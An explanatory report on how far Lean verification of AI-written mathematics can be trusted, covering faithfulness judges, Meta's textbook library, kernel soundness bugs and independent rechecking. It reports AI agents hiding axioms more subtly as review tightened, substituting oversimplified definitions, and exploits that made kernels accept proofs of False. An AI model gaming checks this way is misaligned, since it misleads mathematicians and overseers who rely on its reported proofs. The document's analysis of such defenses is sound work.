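To guard against lenient marking, Rammal and colleagues instructed the judges to give a faithfulness mark of no more than 2 if they described any discrepancy as "meaningful" or "significant". The judges could also search a map of the dependencies between declarations for hidden axioms. But the design had two weaknesses. First, an item could count as done even if its proof relied on another item that still contained `sorry`, so "verified" did not mean that Lean had checked everything down to the axioms. Second,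 the judges marked items after each batch of new code, and when an item failed, the system created tasks for agents to fix it. The 71.3% therefore comes from the same test that the agents had been working to pass.

Rammal and colleagues report that agents hid axioms deep in the code, and hid them more subtly when reviewing became stricter. The most disruptive problem came when an agent replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat at small scales), with an oversimplified definition, which carried the fault into every later theorem about manifolds. The researchers warn against trusting AI judges in advance, and say that their own confidence comes partly from human experts, who inspected the translation of one book and reached conclusions in line with the judges'.

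Lean experts who looked at other books reached a different conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues quote several of them from the Lean community's online chat. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed 56% of the statements and could not find a statement without a fatal error. "The reality is that 0% of the statements here are accurately formalized," he wrote. Only *Geometry of Manifolds* has that percentage in Meta's results, with 40 of 72 statements. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, for which Meta claimed about 60%, and found that the statements the system had proved seemed to be exactly those already in mathlib. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

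Bastounis and colleagues say that these comments refuted Meta's claims. If McCarthy is right, the comments refute the claim for *Geometry of Manifolds*. For the library as a whole, the evidence is a few short comments, with details about only two of the 26 books. A proper count of faithful statements might be much higher for the easier books. Meta reported 99% for its real analysis book, where mathlib already has most of the material.

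The judges approved 40 statements in one book and were wrong about all of them. A judge with 80% accuracy would almost never do that if its mistakes were independent, but they are unlikely to be independent when the statements share definitions. If a judge accepts a bad definition of a manifold, it can also accept every theorem built on it, because each theorem looks right on its own. Accuracy figures from sets of separate items, like MA-Align, don't measure this effect.

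Meta does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. In June, Meta (2026) presented slides that repeat the totals. The slides also list working with Lean experts on "faithfulness checking, anti-cheating and quality control" among the next steps, which may or may not be a response to the criticism.

### Is a faithful translator impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues think that better judges would not fully solve the problem. They argue in five steps that no AI system can be a fully trustworthy translator.

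1. A text can describe a number without showing that it exists.
2. If there is no such number, no translation that Lean accepts can be faithful.
3. A trustworthy translator always answers, either with a faithful translation or by declaring that the text cannot be translated.
4. It therefore has to determine, for any text, whether the number exists.
5. No algorithm can do this for every text.

Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For the polynomial $p_e$, the author considers the natural numbers $n$ that make the equation

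$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

unsolvable when each $x_i$ must also be a natural number, and calls the smallest of them $n_e$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that obviously $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists.

Sometimes it doesn't. If the equation is $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$, every $n$ has a solution, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$. Lean will accept a translation anyway:

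```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

example : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The set in the definition of `m` is empty, so `sInf` returns its default value, 0, and `r` becomes 1. The `example` is then a correct statement about the number 1, which isn't mentioned in the text.

The last step of the argument uses a theorem about equations. For a single $n$, a computer search will find a solution if one exists, but may run forever if there is none. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed how to write an equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when program number $e$ eventually stops on input $n$. Then $n_e$ exists exactly when program $e$ runs forever on some input.

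Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. An oracle, an imaginary device that answers all such questions, could test a program's inputs one at a time and would find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, the testing would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using the oracle can settle all these cases. They also construct more complicated descriptions that stronger oracles cannot settle, at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

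The theorem is correct, and the conclusion follows if one accepts the other steps. It is less clear whether the conclusion matters for translating mathematics. The objections below are this report's own, not from a published reply.

The theorem rules out a translator that is right about all possible texts, but not one that is right about every text anyone has written. Mathematicians rarely define a number without some reason to think it exists, and when they do, its existence is usually much easier to settle than the hardest cases in the theorem. People have no known method for deciding all these cases either. If the argument showed that AI translation cannot be trusted, it would show the same about translation by human experts and about refereeing.

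A translator also does not need to answer every time. If it cannot determine whether $n_e$ exists, it could report this and refer the question to the author. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will have to report in many cases that it cannot answer. The impossibility result no longer applies once this is allowed, but a practical problem remains. Feng and colleagues found that current models seldom detect when the information they are given leaves a question open.

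The second step is the most doubtful. A translator can keep the author's unproved assumption and put it where readers can find it:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (m : ℕ) (hm : IsLeast {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n} m)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (m + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
```

Here `hm` is the assumption that `m` is the least number with the required property. Lean accepts the code without requiring the translator to check whether such a number exists. None does, so the theorem applies to nothing, like a theorem about a field with six elements. But the assumption is now in the statement, so anyone who uses the theorem must supply a number that satisfies it.

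One could reply that the author claims that $n_e$ exists rather than assuming it, so a faithful formal statement would include that claim. The statement would be false for this polynomial and Lean would never accept a proof of it, but it could still be a faithful translation of a false sentence. The translator needs to translate the author's proof that $n_e$ exists or, if the author gives none, report that the proof is missing, and it can do this without knowing whether the claim is true.

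Bastounis and colleagues go further, claiming that systems which guess a translation and check it with Lean are "doomed to mistranslate", because no AI can determine in every case when it should refrain from guessing. They discuss Meta's project as an example, but undecidable equations probably did not cause the errors there. Manifolds exist and have agreed definitions, and Lean experts who read the translated statements could see that they were wrong.

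## Errors in the checker itself, and rechecking with independent kernels

The errors described so far get past a checker that works correctly. A faulty checker can also accept an invalid derivation, in which case premise C fails and the code establishes nothing. People found several such faults in Lean's kernel in 2026, most of them with the help of AI. The developers fixed them and added better tools for rechecking proofs.

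### Why the kernel is small

Lean is designed to meet the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check, so nobody has to trust the much larger software that finds them. In Lean that program is the kernel, and skeptics can also write their own checker and run it on the same proof.

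Some proof assistants do not store proofs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes Robin Milner's older design, which makes "theorem" a protected type of data that only the basic rules of inference can create. This saves a lot of memory, but it normally leaves no proof for a second checker to examine.

Five things can still go wrong in Lean:

- **The logic** could be inconsistent, though only if set theory with inaccessible cardinals is inconsistent too.
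- **The kernel's code** could apply the rules wrongly.
- **The compiler and runtime** could make a correct kernel misbehave. The compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime manages memory and large numbers while it runs.
- **An added axiom** could be false.
- **An unfinished proof** could contain `sorry`.

The last two are not faults in the checker, but someone who hears only that the code compiles can miss them.

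Bugs in Lean's runtime are a concern. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* described a search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. A passage quoted on Hacker News reports two bugs outside the scope of the proofs, one of them a memory error in Lean's runtime.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

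Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

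On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a small proof of `False`, Lean's standard false statement, and reported the bug. Any statement can be proved from `False`, so the bug that allowed a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would also have allowed a proof of it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and new releases followed.

Lean lets users define new types of object by listing the ways to build them. When such a definition refers to itself inside another type, the kernel first rewrites it in a simpler form. De Moura explains that this rewriting dropped any parameter the definition never used, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there and could accept an invalid expression.

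Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name in another kind of expression. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and placed it where the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

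Only a definition passed directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. Lean's usual front end checks the parameters and would have caught the invalid expression. Some people proposed restricting the features that let users bypass the front end. De Moura rejects this because an attacker has other ways around the front end and the kernel must be able to reject bad input on its own.

A mathematician writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit a bug like this by accident. An AI system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code is more worrying. In his May 2026 slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warned that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut".

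### The bug hunt that followed

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The model found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Lean's release notes of August 10 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, which could let through a false theorem, including the two bugs from July. Only two of the five affected users of Comparator, a tool described below.

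De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24. One of the August fixes is especially relevant to rechecking, because nanoda had accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel. Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as equal, so it cannot allow data to be extracted from a proof. Otherwise, if one proof contained the number 0 and another the number 1, 0 would equal 1. The kernel blocks such extractions, but for certain malformed expressions it could not determine whether a proof was involved, and it proceeded as if none was. According to Lean's release notes, lean4lean, another kernel, probably does not have this bug.

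The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault and published it in September as a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains that the fault came from a disagreement between Lean's two ways of evaluating an expression, not from a kernel bug. The kernel can work through the definitions, or Lean can run compiled code, which is faster. For one operation on text, the two methods gave different answers in an extreme case, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem involved about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

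By September 14, AI adversarial testing had led to three more soundness fixes. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 highlight these fixes and additional defensive checks.

These bugs give little reason to doubt older theorems, because a repaired kernel can recheck them. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean's kernels on a common set of tests, the repaired official kernel accepts mathlib, and so do nanoda and lean4lean. On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard rejects both extreme reactions, that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct and that kernel bugs make Lean verification nearly worthless.

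The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that implements its built-in rules for defining new types. Paulson argues that in set theory, or in the simpler type theory that Isabelle/HOL uses, people derive such definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. He grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

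He also wrote on July 30 that he knew of no independent checker that had detected an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught every bug in the first batch from OpenAI's search. That answers most of the objection, although AI found those bugs and nanoda only rejected the bad proofs. Paulson's point about size still holds, and Lean's developers seem to agree with part of it, since they are now renovating the kernel and supporting work on simpler ones.

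### Listing the axioms

The easiest check in Lean is to run `#print axioms` and look for anything beyond the three standard axioms. For Trail of Bits' false proof, the command listed a fourth, which Lean adds whenever a proof relies on compiled code, so trusting the theorem means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel.

A theorem's axiom list can change even when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland ran a one-line proof about even numbers through two versions of Lean. Version 4.35.0 listed two axioms and version 4.36.0 listed three, because the newer version automatically chose a different library proof for one step. The added axiom, `Classical.choice`, is one of the standard three, so it did no harm. But a project that publishes its axiom list should also give the version of Lean.

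An axiom list cannot reveal a kernel bug. It also doesn't show what the symbols in the statement mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example of this, here slightly rewritten:

```lean
local instance plusMeansTimes : Add Nat where
  add := Nat.mul

theorem one_plus_zero : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first two lines make the plus sign mean multiplication. The theorem is then the true statement $1 \times 0 = 0$, but Lean prints it as `1 + 0 = 0`. Rute reports that the theorem passes the build, a recheck of the compiled code and a check of the axiom list.

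### Checking against a fixed statement

Comparator is designed for situations in which one person states a theorem and somebody else, possibly an AI system, submits the proof. The person who wants the theorem writes a file called the challenge, with `sorry` where the proof should go. De Moura's slides have a small example:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

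The challenge asks for a natural number and a proof that it is greater than 37. This solution is valid:

```lean
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

`decide` is a tactic that settles a claim by calculation. The solver could choose 38 because the challenge left that number open, but could not have replaced 37 with 36.

Comparator works in stages.

1. It compiles the challenge and the solution separately, with the untrusted solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the code from tampering with anything outside it.
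2. It exports both as plain lists of definitions, statements and proof objects. The export contains no tactics or other programs that could run during the check.
3. It compares the theorem in the solution with the one in the challenge, including the definitions that the statement uses, and checks that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.
4. It runs a kernel on the exported proof, in a process that the submitted code has never touched.

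The third stage defeats Rute's trick, because a plus sign that means multiplication would not match the one in the challenge. The second and fourth stages stop attacks that need to run alongside the kernel, such as Hulin's. The Collatz exploit worked anyway because it was part of the exported data, so Comparator's public website now also runs nanoda by default. Somebody still has to read the challenge to confirm that it states the right theorem.

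### Kernels with proofs of their own

An author can also recheck a whole project without a challenge file by running `lake check`, a command included in Lean since version 4.35.0. It exports the project and runs a stripped-down version of the official kernel on it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four more kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduced the command in October.

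| Kernel | Language | Origin | What is proved about it | Time to check mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Lean's developers | Not verified | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately by Bailey | Not verified | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro; closely follows the official kernel | Proof unfinished | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, under heavy supervision | Consistent | 17.0 minutes |
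| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Follows con-leche's algorithm | 9.6 minutes |

The Lean Kernel Arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, so a checker that uses several cores can finish sooner than its listed time.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that a kernel written in Lean has a great advantage, because people can use Lean to prove theorems about it. The lean4lean kernel had copied the Collatz bug from the official kernel, and Carneiro's proof about lean4lean does not yet cover the part that contained the bug. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed it.

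Con-leche is the first kernel written in Lean with a finished consistency proof. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes like those in the official kernel, subject to several assumptions:

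- The set theory that contains the models is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. This looks circular, but other kernels can repeat the check. The Arena's tests include an export named after con-leche, which presumably contains the proof, and both nanoda and lean4lean accept it.
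- Lean's compiler and runtime execute con-leche correctly.

De Moura does not list the assumption that the consistency theorem matches its description. A reader has to confirm this because the theorem is itself a formal statement, and Premise B applies to proofs about checkers as it does to any other proof.

Con-ron addresses the assumption about Lean's compiler and runtime by using Rust's instead. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, used AI to translate that program into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning roughly that it accepts a proof only if the algorithm would. The guarantee depends on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly, and it inherits the assumptions about set theory and the official kernel. A compiler or runtime fault could make both programs wrongly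 accept a proof only if similar faults affected both languages.

Neither program handles every feature of Lean yet. Of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, each rejects 94 and declines to judge three. Each also declines six of the 150 valid ones.

### When a second kernel helps

A second kernel adds protection only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the first. For an invalid proof,

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{first accepts}) \times P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepts}).$$

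Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same invalid proof about once in 100 million. If the second kernel also accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, this happens about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

Kernels can share a mistake because one copied it from another, as lean4lean did with the Collatz bug. Con-ron copies con-leche on purpose, so running both gives no extra protection against an error in their common algorithm. Programmers can also make the same mistake independently, as seems to have happened with the official kernel and nanoda in August. The Arena has entries from 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL and TeX, and six of them, none of which comes with Lean, accept the same invalid proof. Two pairs among the six have related names and probably share code.

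The calculation also treats invalid proofs as accidents. A system that searches for code that Lean will accept can combine bugs, and in the Collatz case the two bugs were unrelated. The second kernel still helped, because the exploit needed a bug in each program at the same time. De Moura therefore advises people who rely on a second kernel to keep both kernels up to date.

Kernels sometimes disagree for harmless reasons. One of the Arena's valid tests is an export called `navier-stokes-euler`, evidently OpenAI's code for its two papers on fluids. The official kernel accepts it, as do nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, but lean4lean rejects it, which counts as lean4lean's mistake in the Arena. A disagreement is still worth investigating because, as Lean's developers point out in slides, it can expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

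### What no kernel can detect

Con-leche and con-ron are about the strongest checks available, and both accept the Navier–Stokes code. This is very good evidence for the formal theorem, but it doesn't resolve the discrepancy between the code and Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which states a different bound. The kernels correctly accepted the formal bound because its proof is valid.

More kernels cannot reveal that a translation differs from the written mathematics, because each receives the same formal statement and proof. If a translator has repaired a wrong argument, the repaired proof is valid and every correct kernel must accept it. Correct kernels must also accept a valid proof of a changed statement, such as the weakened Goldbach conjecture that passed six kernel checks.

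In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested which tricks each kind of check can catch, using seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that $2 + 2 = 5$, and one states that 1 is a prime number. The axiom list exposed two of the six deceptive files, and rechecking exposed a third, whose code had avoided the kernel. The other three used misleading definitions and passed every kernel, including nanoda, so only someone who read the definitions could catch them.

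Artificial Wasteland found the same problem in its own work, where presumably nobody was trying to deceive. The site has pages that describe results as machine-checked, based on 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove. The site has since corrected them.

### Proofs with tens of millions of lines

Rechecking also becomes harder as proofs grow. The export of mathlib's 2.5 million lines is 5.9 gigabytes. At the same size per line, the export of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be about 31 gigabytes. De Moura mentions a project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines, whose export would be about 118 gigabytes. These are rough estimates, since AI-written code may export to a different size per line.

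De Moura writes that the current approach to external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. Lean's developers want a more compact export format and incremental checking, which would let an external kernel recheck only the parts of a project that have changed. People in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

Checking a random sample of the lemmas would take less computation but be a much weaker test. If a kernel bug had allowed a single proof of `False`, a sample could easily miss it, and every theorem that relied on it would be worthless as evidence.

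## How a hidden error could spread through mathematics

A mistake in a paper does little harm until somebody relies on it. When a paper comes with Lean code, people may rely on parts of it that Lean hasn't checked. A reader might reuse a faulty lemma, or cite a theorem in a stronger form than the code proves. A wrong definition might end up in a library. Referees might read less closely because Lean has accepted the code, and AI companies might train models on the faulty text. Some of this has happened, but much of it is still hypothetical.

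### Mistakes already in print

Published mathematics contained mistakes long before AI systems wrote any of it. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in research areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. In some cases, there were counterexamples to stated theorems. These results don't give an error rate for mathematics as a whole, because he didn't pick the papers at random and doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

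One of the faulty papers was his own, published in *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. The proof of its Theorem 17 wrongly describes the kernels of certain functions (which inputs each function sends to the same output). He had wondered for some time whether the calculation was right, and his co-author had found the same problem a few months before the AI did. The theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected, but the faulty proof has been in print for about three years. The mistake in Roby's proof about divided powers lasted far longer, about sixty years, before Chambert-Loir came across it.

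Finding a mistake doesn't always remove it from the literature. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections, so experts often know about mistakes that nobody has written down. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks statistics papers with Lean and language models, found several problems in a paper whose published corrigendum mentions none of them. The journal version adds a missing condition to one lemma and one proposition, but the other problems remain. None of them affects the main result.

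Errors in written proofs are common enough that a hidden one would not be new, but people could treat it differently. A specialist reading an ordinary paper knows that it may contain mistakes and may have heard about some of them, whereas a reader who believes that Lean has checked every line has less reason to look for any.

### Reusing a step or a method

Mathematicians can quickly reuse a paper's results, and they often take a lemma or technique as well as the main theorem. OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs on August 1, 2026. By September 10, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) already listed several papers that built on them. One of the ten results constructs a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to get different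 examples, and Kun and Thom studied how the proof works and found more.

This reuse isn't known to have spread an error, since the assessments that Sienicki and Sienicki examined contain no confirmed mathematical error in any of the main results. Reuse can also expose mistakes, because somebody who adapts a construction has to understand how it works. Repeating a result without adapting it is much less likely to expose them. Wolfram MathWorld, an online reference work, has added OpenAI's results to eleven entries, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked the proofs.

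An error spread on a small scale within OpenAI's October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three within 24 hours of publishing them.

None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project blog, so the withdrawals are not a failure of formal checking. A faithful translation of the first manuscript would probably have stopped at the sign error. If a translator had worked around the error without reporting it, Lean would have accepted the code while the manuscript kept its mistake. Anyone who then copied the construction from the manuscript would have copied the mistake too, and Lean would have appeared to support it.

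### Citing more than the code proves

Mathematicians will usually cite the written theorem in later papers, because that is the version people can read. If the Lean code proves something weaker, they will be citing a theorem that Lean has not checked.

In Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the written bound uses $m + 4$ derivatives and the Lean bound uses $m + 5$. Suppose a later author has a function $F$ and can bound its first four derivatives but not its fifth. With $m = 0$, the written lemma bounds the size of the solution $N^{-1}F$, but the Lean version doesn't apply because it needs a bound on the fifth derivative. The author's step is probably fine, since the written bound appears to be correct, but the Lean code is no evidence for it.

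A misprint in a published theorem creates a much wider gap. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalizes part of the proof of a famous result about quantum entanglement and computation. The theorem involves three parameters, $k$, $m$ and $d$, and the printed version requires

$$k \ge md, \qquad\text{but the proof needs}\qquad k \ge 400\,md.$$

If $m = 10$ and $d = 5$, the printed condition allows $k = 50$, but the proof works only for $k \geq 20{,}000$. The Lean version uses the stricter condition, and the project records the change in a numbered note. Without that note, someone could apply the printed theorem with $k = 1{,}000$ and believe that the Lean proof covers this case. The theorem may well be true for $k = 1{,}000$, but neither the printed proof nor the Lean proof establishes it.

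Extra assumptions have the same effect. In one of the Paper2Lean translations, the system assumed that an object with several useful properties exists, whereas the original paper constructs the object and proves those properties. Bai and colleagues explain that this can make the formal theorem strictly weaker than the written one. The repaired version derives the properties. Extra assumptions also appeared when GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). A comparison with the manuscript two days later showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that did not follow from the paper's own. Further work removed those assumptions.

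Sometimes a paper claims more than has been formalized. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic four-sphere, a space with the topology of the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six papers also state that there are infinitely many. A later paper that needs infinitely many exotic spheres has to rely on the written argument, because the accepted proof covers only one.

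All of these gaps are real. But none of the examples includes a later paper that went wrong because its author trusted the stronger version, so that last step is still hypothetical.

### What a wrong library statement can damage

Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in mathlib could invalidate every later result that builds on it. Mohammad and Sheikh similarly argue that a theorem with a silently weakened assumption becomes a lemma for "downstream proofs that should not exist". Neither paper gives an example from mathlib, and the warning is too strong for a lemma with an accepted proof.

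If the kernel has correctly accepted a lemma, the lemma is true as formally stated, and so is anything Lean derives from it, even if the lemma doesn't say what its author meant. This holds even when the formal statement has a weaker assumption than the author intended. The lemma then applies to more cases, but it would have no proof if it were false in any of them.

The swapped version of the extreme value theorem, for example, is true of every function, so it doesn't provide a point where a function attains its maximum. If a later proof tries to get such a point from this lemma, Lean will report an error. The library contains a useless lemma with a misleading name, but no false theorem follows from it.

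A wrong definition is more dangerous, because it can change what later theorems mean. In the following code the definition of a prime number forgets to exclude 1:

```lean
import Mathlib

def MyPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem divides_everything :
    ∃ p : ℕ, MyPrime p ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, p ∣ n :=
  ⟨1, fun d hd => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp hd), fun n => one_dvd n⟩
```

The `def` lines define $p$ as prime if its only divisors are 1 and $p$ itself. Under the theorem, a single prime divides every natural number, which is false for ordinary primes. The proof uses $p = 1$, which meets the definition because its only divisor is 1, and which divides everything. Lean is right to accept the proof because the theorem is true of `MyPrime`, but a reader who takes `MyPrime` to mean "prime" will believe something false. Every later theorem that mentions `MyPrime` needs the same caution,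 even if it is stated and proved correctly.

A wrong definition affects the meaning of a theorem only if the theorem's statement depends on it, directly or through other definitions. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could therefore contain a misnamed definition and still prove the theorem, because the statement uses only mathlib notions. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is more exposed to such errors, but much less than its size suggests. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code, and the definitions the statement depends on take up around 5,600 of them.

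Results admitted without proof are the other exception. If a project takes a theorem from another paper as an axiom, or leaves its proof as `sorry`, and the theorem is false, the warning about everything built on it is justified. A false assumption in a theorem's own statement is less destructive, but it can leave the theorem with no cases to apply to. *KAPPA* reports that one of its drafts misstated an outside result that it used as an input. The misstated result was false and would have made the main theorem vacuous, but a checking stage rejected the draft.

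People can also spread an error that Lean would not. Mohammad and Sheikh worry that someone might cite a trivial formal fact as if it were a deep theorem, and this part of their argument is right. A mathematician who finds `extreme_value` in a library and never reads its conclusion could cite it in a written proof and get no error message.

There is some evidence that faulty formal statements get into shared resources. In Meta's textbook library, an oversimplified definition of a manifold affected every later theorem about manifolds. *Maestro* (2026), which presents an AI system for developing formal proofs, reports disproofs of 22 statements from public benchmarks. Most were faulty translations. One, from a Putnam competition problem about a function $f$, should have concluded that $f(1/2)$ is irrational. The benchmark instead had `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as $f(1)/2$. Under the problem's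 assumptions, $f(1)$ is a divergent sum, so Lean gives it the default value 0, and $0/2$ is rational.

Another of the 22 was already wrong in its source paper. The maintainers of that benchmark later removed it, along with one other statement that Maestro had disproved. People use benchmark statements to test AI systems and seldom build new theorems on them, whereas they do build on statements in libraries. Maestro also found only false statements that it could disprove, so it would have missed a true statement with the wrong meaning.

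When someone finds a wrong definition in Lean, the code shows which theorems depend on it, and recompiling after a correction shows which proofs no longer work. A proof that still compiles may now prove a different statement, but readers at least know which theorems to check. Written mathematics has no such record, so people who relied on a faulty lemma may never learn of the error.

### The odds with fifty definitions

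Even a low error rate adds up when a statement depends on many definitions. If there are 50, and each is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

With the error rate of about 4% that experts found among Paper2Lean's formal items, the same calculation gives 87%.

The assumption that errors are independent is weak, because one AI system often writes many of a project's definitions, and if it misunderstands a convention it may do so every time. Suppose the 50 definitions fall into five groups of ten, and each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of at least one error drops to 4.9%, but any error now means at least ten wrong definitions. If all 50 always fail together, the chance is 1%. At the other extreme, if no two are ever wrong at the same time, it is 50%.

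The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every definition. Suppose that 45 of the definitions come from mathlib and each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, while the other five are new and each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one is wrong is then about 23%, nearly all of it from the new ones. These rates are made up, but a reader with limited time should start with the new definitions.

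Finally, the calculation assumes that no one has proved the theorem yet. A proof can make an error in the definitions much less likely, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

### Referees and Lean code

If Lean has accepted a proof, a busy referee may feel that there is little left to check. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how referees check papers with and without Lean code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

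The audit by Sienicki and Sienicki is weak evidence against the worry. All ten of OpenAI's August results had Lean proofs without a `sorry`, yet reviewers still read the written arguments and complained about them. One asked for major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because parts of the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. But these reviewers were part of a project set up to scrutinize the proofs, so they may have been more careful than journal referees would be.

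Once a referee has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem, there is little point in spending months checking whether the theorem is true. The harm comes if the referee also stops reading the written proof while the journal still presents that proof as correct.

This would weaken one of the usual reasons for trusting a long proof. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, mention the idea that if a proof contained a major error, someone would have spotted it by now. That reasoning requires people to keep reading the proof. If everyone skips reading it because they assume Lean has checked it, years without a reported error will be little evidence that the text is correct.

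### Wrong proofs as training data

AI companies train their models on large amounts of mathematical writing. Bastounis and colleagues argue that incorrect written proofs would therefore harm future AI systems as well as human readers. They present no data on this, and the size of the effect is hard to guess.

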